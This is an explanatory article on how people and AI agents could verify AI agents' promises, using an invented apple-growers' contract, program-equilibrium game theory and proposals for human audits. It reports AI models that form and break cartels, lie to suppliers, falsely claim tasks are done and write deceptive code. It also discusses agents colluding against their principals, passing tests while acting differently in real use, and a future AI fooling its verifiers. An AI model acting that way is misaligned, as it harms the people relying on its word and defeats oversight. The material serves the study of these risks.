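# Delegated verification of AI agents' commitments: auditors, proofs and verifier models

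## Why people would have to delegate the checking of an AI agent's promises

An AI agent is a computer system built around an AI model that acts for a person or a company, for example by writing to suppliers, placing orders and moving money. Some of its messages contain commitments, which are promises about its own future conduct that another party relies on. The people who receive these promises usually cannot check them, because they cannot interpret the model or judge a technical certificate about it. Delegated verification means relying on someone or something else to check the promise, such as an auditor, a mathematical proof or a second AI model.

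Suppose a cooperative of apple growers signs a five-year supply contract with an AI trading agent. A commodity trading company runs the agent and is the party a court would recognise, but the agent sets the prices and sends the orders. The agent promises never to pay less than 60 cents a kilo, whatever the market price, and never to resell the growers' data on yields, costs and harvest dates, which it needs for planning shipments and which rival buyers would pay for. The growers turn away other buyers and replant some of their land with the variety the contract specifies. The cooperative employs a manager and a part-time bookkeeper, neither of whom has ever examined a neural network.

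The case is invented, but it is close to what AI agents already do. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the machine had grown within a year into AI-run stores and cafes. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and run them in the real world for profit, although none of the first ventures listed had made more than four sales and all were losing money.

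### What the agent consists of

The trading agent is built around a neural network, a very long calculation that turns text into text. The calculation depends on the network's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs were roughly what the developer wanted. Ordinary code feeds the network text, carries out the actions specified in its output, stores its notes and runs it again when a delivery is due. The trading company also gives the agent written instructions. All of this runs on hardware, often rented machines in a data centre that neither the growers nor the company will ever visit.

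A promise can fail at any of these points, even if nobody changes the weights. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that never runs until the user writes again. They gave models 293 requests that could prompt such promises, in five set-ups with different tools. With no tools and no information about what would happen after the conversation, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies, either promising something they could not do or reporting something as done when they had not done it. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also graded the answers, including its own. Even with the right tools, every model made some promises without the tool call needed to keep them. The growers' price floor also depends on the surrounding code. If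 that code keeps no lasting record of the 60 cents, the agent that promised it in March will have no trace of it at the next harvest.

The growers could not check the agent's promise by hiring an expert to read its weights. In a conventional trading program, a programmer could find the line that compares the offer with 60 cents and raises it if it is lower. The weights contain no such line. They are unlabeled numbers, each of which affects a great many outputs, and those outputs also depend on text that has not arrived yet, such as next year's market report or an email from head office. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the task to reading brains. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them, yet years of work on emulating the animal have left most of its workings unexplained. Nobody could predict a salamander's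 next action from a snapshot of its brain, let alone its motives an hour later.

Neural networks are easier to check than brains in one respect, because anyone who has the weights can copy the network and run it as often as they like. But those runs only sample its behaviour, and they may miss the case the growers care about most, the one year when the market drops far below the floor.

### Four questions inside one

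"Can we verify it?" combines four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered. Some proposals already separate some of these questions. For example, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists agent IDs, which identify a particular agent, separately from commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents.

The question of identity is whether the agent that trades with the growers is the one that somebody examined. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes this problem. A provider advertises a model that gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability P_spec(*y* | *x*), but the customer receives answers drawn from a distribution P_actual(*y* | *x*). The provider is honest if the two distributions are the same, and has substituted another model if they differ on some prompts. The auditor has to determine which is true from prompts and answers alone,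 even when the provider takes countermeasures.

Such swaps do seem to happen. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 access points from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven of the access points failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of the genuine model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Grey-market resellers are close to a worst case, and a fingerprint gives only probable evidence. Still, the trading company may itself rent its model from somebody else, so it could make its promise in good faith and be wrong about which model it is running.

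Execution has to be checked for each run. The growers might know which agent the company owns and still not know whether that agent, with the stated code and instructions, set the price on last Tuesday's order. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which no single answer can reveal. An odd-looking answer proves little, because honest providers also differ in their randomness settings and the default instructions they add. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers and external auditors typically see a fixed interface and must check after the fact, with no control over the sampling or the internal logs. A company that wanted to escape the price floor on certain days would not need a second model, because it could add one sentence to the agent's instructions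 on those days.

Even if both of those answers are satisfactory, they leave open the agent's disposition, which is what it would do when keeping its word costs money. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted. Customers had no reason to regret the end of this price-fixing deal, but Sol still broke it once the others relied on it.

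Larger experiments have produced less consistent results. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games in which every player has announced a move and then privately chooses one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to the growers' risk, because the experimenters wrote the announcements and told the models to maximise their payoff. A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let three models make their own announcements over ten rounds, and the rate of broken ones varied widely between games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where somebody has to make a sacrifice for everyone. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke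 between 10.2% and 98.6%, depending on the game.

The announcements in these games were not binding, and a model may well give more weight to a signed contract. But the spread in the results should worry the growers. They would learn very little about how the agent would behave with the market at 45 cents from a trial season at 80 cents, when honoring the price floor costs it nothing.

A promise can also fail without greed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of scripted workplace chats, found that larger models dropped a promise on anyone's direct say-so, whether or not they had made it to that person. Someone in the trading company's purchasing office might therefore end the price floor with one careless message.

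Another question is continuity, meaning whether the promise binds the agent's later versions. Five years is a very long time for a promise to hold when models can change within months. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) appeared about two months after the first reports on Claude Opus 5 in the same simulation, and the newer models already behaved differently. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Sol was the first of them that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The models faced different rivals in the two rounds, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a company that updates its model, as every company does, can undo a promise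 without anyone deciding to break it. Examining the old version would not have warned the growers. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their resellers, for whom a pass in one period establishes nothing about the next.

### What an unchecked promise is worth

Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to cause others to have a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. Sincerity alone doesn't achieve this, because others also need reason to believe the agent, and giving them that reason is the expensive part.

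Suppose that, compared with selling elsewhere, the contract gains the growers €200,000 over five years if the agent keeps its promises and costs them €600,000 if it does not. If G is the gain, L is the loss and *p* is the share of agents making such promises that keep them, signing pays on average only if *p*G > (1 − *p*)L. This means *p* must exceed L/(G + L), which is 75% with these figures. If only 70% of such agents would keep their word, signing loses €40,000 on average and the growers should decline, even though seven in ten of the agents they turn away would have been honest. An honest agent cannot solve this by insisting that it will keep its promises, since a dishonest one can write the same sentences.

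Suppose a check passes every honest agent but also passes a fraction *f*, the false-pass rate, of the agents that will break their promise. Among the agents that pass, the honest share is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *f* is 20%, that share is 92%, and signing then gains the growers about €137,000 on average. So even a check with a fairly high false-pass rate can make a deal worth signing when it otherwise wouldn't be, provided the growers know roughly what the rate is, which they can't measure themselves.

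Without credible commitment people also spend heavily on protecting themselves. Leskelä cites the standard view in international relations that states find conflict hard to avoid indefinitely mainly because nothing reliably binds them to peaceful agreements, and they arm accordingly. The growers' version is humbler: keep a second buyer warm, replant less, hand over vague data. (Credibility has its own dangers, since it makes threats work better too.)

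Contract law has long helped growers deal with people whose intentions they could not check. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) explain in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* why it only partly does the same for AI agents. The law does not generally recognise an agent as a person, and even if it did, liability alone would give the agent no reason to care about a breach. The company behind the agent may remain liable, which helps with the price floor because the growers see every payment, can prove a shortfall and can sue for the difference if the company is still solvent. The data promise is much harder to enforce. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the growers may never learn that their data was sold, and damages cannot undo a rival's knowledge of their costs.

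### Who might do the checking

People routinely deal with this sort of problem by having someone else do the checking. A laboratory tests the growers' fruit for pesticide residues. The growers accept the reading on a buyer's weighbridge because an inspector calibrates it, and their bank lends against accounts that an accountant has checked. The specialist knows what to look for, and one examination can serve hundreds of customers. A company will also open its books to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality when it would never open them to everyone it trades with, and developers of commercial models guard the weights more closely than most firms guard their books.

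People could delegate the checking of an AI agent's promises to four candidates. Human auditors and certification bodies would examine the company and its agent and vouch for what they found. Cryptographic and machine-checked proofs would let a small program confirm a statement about a computation, no matter who ran it. Attesting hardware would sign a statement of which code it is running. Verifier models, which are AI models that check other AI systems, would have abilities closer to the agent's own. Agents may come to check one another this way in any case, and make bargains that people cannot join.

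The candidates can work together. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most €2,000. A proof checker blocks any booking that lacks a proof that it complies with the contract, and attestation shows both sides which software is doing the checking. An AI model, fixed in advance, rates the hotels. A third party that both sides trust can host the whole system. The design tries to block dishonest actions without trying to find out whether the agency's agent is honest.

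One view is that none of the four will work, because each either faces the same unreadable network or checks something other than what the agent will do. Leskelä gives this view some support, even for a checker much abler than any human. Agents might jointly build an arbitrator with vastly more computing power than any of them, but it could still be unable to read a complex network. It would probably have to judge honesty partly from an agent's history and from small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and it might cost more to run than the extra trade was worth. Inspecting a perfectly readable agent would not be enough either, since the agent could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand. The trading agent, for example, might pass every test after it had put the harvest data in another program's files.

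## The case that AI agents can verify one another and people cannot

If AI agents could read one another's networks, a branch of game theory gives a precise reason to expect that they could make commitments to one another that hold without courts, reputations or goodwill. An agent that could not read another's network would be no better placed than the growers. People who cannot read the networks would not get comparable commitments, even from the same agents.

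### Games between programs that can read each other

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two trading agents swap confidential forecasts once and will never deal again. Each can keep the other's forecast private, which counts as cooperating, or sell it, which counts as defecting. Their scores, with agent A's first, might be these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
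| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A scores 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and so does B. Both therefore score 1, when they could have scored 3 by both cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs.

When two parties deal repeatedly, they often keep their promises because each can punish the other next time. That threat disappears once one side no longer needs the other, so a single round is the harder test of a promise.

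The argument for defecting assumes that neither player's action can depend on how the other decides. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz dropped that assumption. In his version, each player hands in a program, and each program receives the full text of the other before it acts. Running the programs on each other's text produces a pair of actions, which determine the players' scores. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could raise its own score by changing only its own program.

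Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but there is now a better one, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's text exactly matches its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and credit earlier versions to Howard and McAfee. Two CliqueBots cooperate and score 3 each. A player who submits anything else meets defection and scores at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The promise "I will cooperate if you will" is credible without an enforcer because the program carries it out and the other side has read the program.

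CliqueBot is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which adding one irrelevant comment to a copy's code makes the original defect. Agents from two different companies would almost never have identical text.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues used proofs about a program's behavior instead of comparing program texts. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also encode statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

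The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the proofs seem to depend on each other endlessly, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Löb showed that if the axioms prove □X → X, where □X means "a proof of X exists", they also prove X.

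Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If a proof of A exists, the second FairBot's search finds it and that program cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Both facts follow from the code, and the axioms can prove them.
2. If proofs of A and of B both exist, then A and B are both true.
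3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This is the implication that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of X. The axioms therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a self-referential sentence to explain how a circle like this gets started: "If this sentence has a proof, the two programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The axioms can then also prove that it has one, and together these two facts give a proof that the programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is what the sentence states. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, so the programs cooperate.

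FairBots do not have to be copies of each other. They can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different axioms, so the result matters for agents built by separate companies.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gives up the 2 extra points it could have gained by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the same opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with other PrudentBots and with FairBots, is as hard to cheat as they are, and exploits the unconditional cooperator. If the growers sign regardless of what the trading agent is disposed to do later, they are unconditional cooperators, and an agent built like PrudentBot would keep its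 word to other agents but break its word to the growers.

### Programs that have to stop searching

FairBot can search for a proof without limit, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues studied a limited version called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none shows that the other program will cooperate. They proved that two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. They also asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. Given about five minutes for discussion, about 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect.

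The mirror image of DUPOC is CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large *k*, two CUPODs defect against each other by the same self-fulfilling logic, even though their rule sounds more generous. Duclaux and colleagues showed that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates at every *k* in the proof system they used. Cooperating by default is therefore a poor policy against a program that can read that policy.

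Programs can cooperate this way even when they are uncertain what the other will do. Critch and colleagues also describe a version that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%.

The obstacle is computing time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof when a program searches possible proofs in alphabetical order. Two programs could finish in a fraction of a second by trying a known proof first, as Critch and colleagues point out, but only if their designs are similar enough for that proof to fit. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how large *k* must be. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search impractical, and they found the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs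 and confirming them with a proof checker. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof in about two months, so AI is already doing much of the reasoning that such bargaining would need.

### Why people would be left out

Levine writes that programs can be fully transparent to one another "in a way humans cannot". People have to rely on tone of voice and facial expressions, and on contracts, treaties and audits, which cost more. Levine adds that agents might use the same transparency to collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not match or detect.

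Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FairBot's inventors, and his colleague Nate Soares take this much further in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. If people let it grow into a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, it promises to devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, because the AI would not keep its promise.

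Yudkowsky and Soares begin with human honor, which sometimes leads people to keep promises that no longer benefit them. They argue that people have it because a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than an ability to work out when cheating would damage their reputation, and they doubt that training would produce the same distaste in an AI. They also note that human honor is unreliable, especially when one side has become much stronger, as when European powers broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them.

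A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promise to people, since nobody could punish it. The question is then whether it could have bound itself earlier, while it still needed their consent. In the program games, FairBot gives its opponent a reason to cooperate only because FairBot's own action depends on what the opponent will do. Likewise, people give an AI a reason to keep its promise only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. If they would have released any AI that made the same promise, a mature AI can see that its conduct made no difference to their choice, and that it gains nothing by keeping the promise.

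On this view, a promise binds an agent only toward those who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers, so the same agent may well be honest with one party and dishonest with another. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an agent to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics but offers broken cars to everyone else.

Desperation for a deal doesn't make an AI's commitment easier to verify. In one scenario, a laboratory's reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI both have strong reasons to want a deal, but the laboratory still cannot distinguish an AI that has bound itself from one that is lying or sincerely mistaken about itself. If the laboratory accepts because even poor odds are better than the rival's AI, it will accept whether or not its AI would keep the deal, and an AI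 that breaks the deal loses nothing by doing so.

The AI might offer people theories and tools for interpreting its own weights, but they would then have to know whether they could trust them. A fairly weak AI could be wrong about how it will behave after it matures, and a very capable one could probably build a tool that fooled its users. Safeguards have the same problem, because an AI clever enough to design robust ones could also leave itself a way around them.

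Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an early AI can bind its successor at all. They would treat the mature AI as a different person from the early one, and they cautiously compare the early AI's promise to one that a person made at age four. Someone verifying the promise would therefore have to work out what the early AI will become and how that later mind will decide, as well as whether the early AI sincerely expects to keep the deal. The growers face a smaller version of this problem whenever the trading company updates its model, although they can insist on a new examination after each update.

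Some pessimists add that trying to verify an AI's promises is pointless, because anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify a complicated bargain with it could use that understanding to build an AI that behaves well without a bargain. This argument is quite persuasive when the promise covers the future of the universe. It is much weaker for a promise to pay at least 60 cents a kilo, since someone could confirm that the payment code enforces that minimum without knowing how to build a trustworthy AI.

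The rest of the argument is also somewhat less convincing for ordinary agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people. A trading company also has reasons to keep its deals, since a court can seize its assets and it will want other suppliers next year. But their central point still applies to ordinary agents. If the growers would sign on the same terms with an agent that will keep the deal and one that will break it, any check they have done gives the agent no reason to be the kind that keeps it.

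The objection about tools applies to tools that the AI itself supplies, so it does not rule out relying on someone else's judgment, even if that person is fallible. A car buyer who knows nothing about engines can bring a mechanic who does not work for the salesman, and the salesman then has to deal with someone who can judge the car. Critch and colleagues similarly suggest that human institutions could send representatives to inspect each other's policies and staff, then attach the inspection records to a signed statement that both will cooperate.

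### How accurate a borrowed check must be

The arithmetic that follows is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose a deal is worth *V* to an agent and keeping its side of the deal costs *c*. A check passes agents that will keep the promise with chance *t*, and passes agents that will break it with chance *f*, the false-pass rate. An agent that fails the check gets no deal and gains nothing. An agent disposed to keep its promise can then expect *t*(*V* − *c*), and an agent disposed to break it can expect *fV*. Keeping pays at least as well as breaking when

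*t*(*V* − *c*) ≥ *fV*, which is the same as *f*/*t* ≤ 1 − *c*/*V*.

Let *V* be 100 and let the check pass 95% of keepers. The highest false-pass rate that still makes keeping worthwhile depends on what the promise costs:

| Cost of keeping the promise | Highest tolerable false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.475 |
| 90 | 0.095 |

A check can be less reliable when the promise costs little to keep. If a contract is worth 100 to an agent and keeping its promise costs 20, the agent is better off honest even if the verifier catches only one in four dishonest agents. If keeping the promise costs 90, the verifier has to catch more than nine in ten. The growers therefore need to know how much the trading company's promise could cost it. The price floor costs the company almost nothing in an ordinary year, but it might cost most of what the contract is worth if the market collapses, and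 the check has to be reliable enough for that year.

Courts can provide part of the deterrence. Suppose breaking the promise brings expected damages of 50. An agent that breaks it and still passes verification then keeps only half of the 100, and at a cost of 90 the tolerable false-pass rate doubles to 0.19. The growers can rely on damages to back the price floor, but hardly at all to back the promise about their data.

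The formula also shows what the pessimists are claiming. If people cannot tell keepers from breakers at all, then *f* equals *t*, and an agent has no incentive to keep a promise that requires it to give anything up. An agent that is good at passing tests might even push *f* above *t*. But if keeping the promise means giving up only a millionth of what the agent gains, any check even very slightly better than chance would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a check could exist for a superintelligence, which would be trying to defeat it.

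All this concerns the agent's incentives. The buyer needs the check to be good enough for a different reason, which the used car makes clear. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A good purchase gains $2,000 and a bad one loses $8,000. If half of the cars work, buying without a check loses $3,000 on average. With a check, the average result per car offered is

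0.5 × *t* × 2,000 − 0.5 × *f* × 8,000,

which is above zero only if *f* is less than a quarter of *t*. With *t* at 0.95, the false-pass rate must be below about 0.24.

A check can satisfy the buyer and still be too weak to keep agents honest. With a false-pass rate of 0.2 and a promise that costs the agent 90 out of 100 to keep, the buyer makes a small profit if half of agents keep their promises. But an agent gains 20 on average by breaking the promise and only 9.5 by keeping it, so agents that can choose will break it, and developers who care only about profit will build agents that do. If the share of keepers falls from a half to a fifth, the same check loses the buyer money, and the false-pass rate must be below 0.06 to avoid a loss. The growers' expected gain of about €137,000 from a check with a 20% false-pass rate has the same weakness, since it assumes that 70% of agents keep their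 promises however good the check is.

Repeated attempts weaken a check too. If an agent that should fail can try five independent auditors, each with a false-pass rate of 0.095, it has about a 39% chance that at least one approves it. A certificate is therefore much stronger evidence if auditors must also publish failures.

### Whether agents receive the real program

In the program games, each player receives the other's true program, but a real agent receives a file that may not be the program the other side runs. The trading company could send another company's agent the weights of an honest model and run a different one. Even an agent that could read weights perfectly would learn only that the model in the file was honest. Letting the other agent inspect the machine would help somewhat, but a second machine elsewhere might place the orders. The games also fix both programs once the players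 have exchanged them, whereas the trading company can change its agent the day after signing.

Duclaux and colleagues proved how much depends on this. They considered players who can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the other side and takes any action they like. In that case, the stable outcomes of the program game in which neither player randomizes are exactly those of the ordinary game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection. An agent's ability to read is worthless if what it reads doesn't constrain what the other side does. (Between the extremes, cooperation in their simulations mostly rose with how much each program could learn about the other.)

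They give testing as an example. If an agent can observe another agent only on a set of test inputs, the other can behave differently on all other inputs, provided that it can distinguish tests from real situations. This is a problem for the most obvious way of checking a neural network, which is to run a copy of it in the tempting situation. Levine describes strategies that rely on such simulation. Each program simulates the other and copies what it sees, with a small chance of acting without a simulation so that the process eventually ends. These strategies require no proofs or understanding of the weights, but they do require the simulated agent to behave as the real one would.

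So AI agents face the same questions of identity, execution and continuity as the growers, and being more intelligent does not resolve them. The agents would need hardware that attests to what it is running, or an equivalent, and people might be able to use that too.

### Whether an AI can read another's weights today

Until very recently, the idea that an agent with the right weights could simply read them was speculation. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small neural networks as text and asked what the networks did. It correctly named the game that each of four networks had learned to play. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two small language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). It succeeded with all three pairs of models when it could also look at their internal attention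 patterns on prompts it had written.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on new networks, with more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all six runs, two for each of three pairs. That is probably better than luck, and sycophancy is much closer to a disposition than a game's name is. But Claude was choosing between two models, one of which was known to be sycophantic. A verifier checking the growers' agent would have no honest version of it for comparison.

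Elsewhere Claude often guessed from what was familiar. It answered "English" in all 15 runs on small language models, although only one of the three had learned from English text. In 11 of 21 runs on image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles, it said they had learned from handwritten digits. It did better with Atari games, identifying three of four, in 14 of 20 attempts, from networks of about 13,600 weights.

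Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 could not run the networks or use any tools. It did some impressive arithmetic and worked out that one network had gone through only about three training steps. But it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals in a well-known set of test images, and it labelled as "frog" an output whose main feature responded most strongly to trees. In another test, Ahmed reordered a network's outputs. Claude still found that they fell into two groups, but every pair of classes it named was wrong because it assumed the usual order. These were mostly single runs, and they tested only Claude's ability to read weights unaided.

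A model trained for the job can do better on a very small scale. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that learned to calculate the output of a tiny one-layer network from its weights. It began the last stage of training at 88–93% accuracy on real networks it had never seen. The hard part was combining many steps of calculation, even with every weight available. A commercial model has vastly more weights and many more layers, and calculating one output is still far short of predicting what a network would do in a bad harvest year. Even a model that read weights very well would face further limits in identifying a disposition from them.

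An AI agent cannot yet read a commercial model's weights to find out whether the model will keep a promise, but this could become possible. Kundu's Claude succeeded at a task that Astra had failed at earlier the same year, and AI has lately improved very fast at other kinds of technical reasoning.

### What happened when language models submitted programs

Agents could avoid the weights altogether by handing the decision to a short program that both sides can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well language models understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still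 84.2% after the experimenters replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

These are 2025 models, and current ones would very likely do better. The 88% accuracy reflects both false passes and false failures, so it doesn't imply a false-pass rate of 12%. The strategies also weren't written to deceive readers.

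The experimenters then had two copies of the open model Kimi K2 play against each other in ten stages. In each stage, each copy wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Every program received its opponent's code while it ran. Between stages, each model could study the code its opponent had just used and write a new program. The game used the scores from the table above (5, 3, 1 and 0), and the experimenters repeated the procedure ten times for each pairing. They also used a second game in which two players collect colored coins on a grid and harm each other by taking the wrong color. Some players were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped.

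The players instructed to deceive wrote misleading code and took some points from the honest players, but overall they did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types multiply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over.

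The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The models still saw the old code between stages, and a GPT-4o judge classed only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done. But even with nearly perfect transparency, the programs came to rely mostly on past moves, as people do with trading partners whose intentions they cannot inspect.

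*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which human programmers wrote programs that each received their opponent's source code. Analyzing that code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

Some models cooperate without verifying anything about their opponent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which nine models were told how similar their opponent was to them before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Models typically switched to full cooperation when the reported similarity reached between 60% and 80%. Gemini, Grok and one of the Qwen models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An agent that responds to an unverified number is closer to CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, than to FairBot, and a dishonest agent could exploit it by reporting a high score.

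The experiments with submitted programs worked partly because the programs were short and readable, and people can read short programs too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count that as an advantage, since regulators and security teams could inspect what the agents submit. The cooperative's bookkeeper couldn't read such a program, but a programmer could check it in an afternoon. At present, AI agents are best at checking one another in cases where people could also hire someone to check. When a promise depends on the weights of a large network, neither agents nor people have a reliable way to check it. If AI becomes good at reading weights before people have a checker they can rely on, the growers will be at a disadvantage first on promises like the one about their data, which depends on what the agent does when nobody can see the result.

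## The case for trusted human auditors and certification bodies

Bank customers rely on auditors to check ledgers they don't inspect themselves, and airline passengers, very few of whom could recognise a cracked wing, rely on inspectors. These auditors and inspectors have access to the books or the aircraft, work to published standards, and can lose their licence or be sued if they approve something they should have failed. Supporters of this arrangement see no reason to treat AI agents differently. On their view, the growers would need an expert who is given access by the trading company and has a good deal to lose by being wrong.

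Nobody can yet read a promise out of a large model's weights, but broken promises often leave evidence elsewhere that auditors can examine. For example, a purchasing manager may have added a line to the agent's instructions, or the company may have installed a new model without testing it against old contracts. Another supplier may have complained last year and received a quiet settlement. Financial auditors can't read a chief executive's mind either, so they check who can authorise a payment and whether the company's records agree with the bank's.

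Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. They argue that publishing more information would not close the gap, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also expect careful developers to gain from audits, because a careless rival can otherwise make the same claims at lower cost. Leaders of the early aviation industry similarly supported the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential until the federal government made them safer.

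Auditing and certification have a mixed record, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed excessive self-certification, and the auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed enormous frauds. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out AI audits and so have an interest in the proposal, although not every author endorses every claim in it.

### An audit from claim to report

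Brundage and colleagues wrote their procedure for developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They exclude companies that only use another developer's model, as the growers' trading company probably does, and add that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The steps would still suit the trading company.

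An audit starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "Since 1 March, every order to a contracted grower has passed through code that rejects prices below 60 cents", rather than "Our agent is trustworthy". The auditor should set the criteria, because a company will tend to choose ones it meets. The auditor also has to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means checking one part correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, the trading company might run four purchasing agents and offer only the best-behaved one for inspection. Or the pricing agent might be sound while a separate program, which the company didn't mention, copies the harvest data to the sales department.

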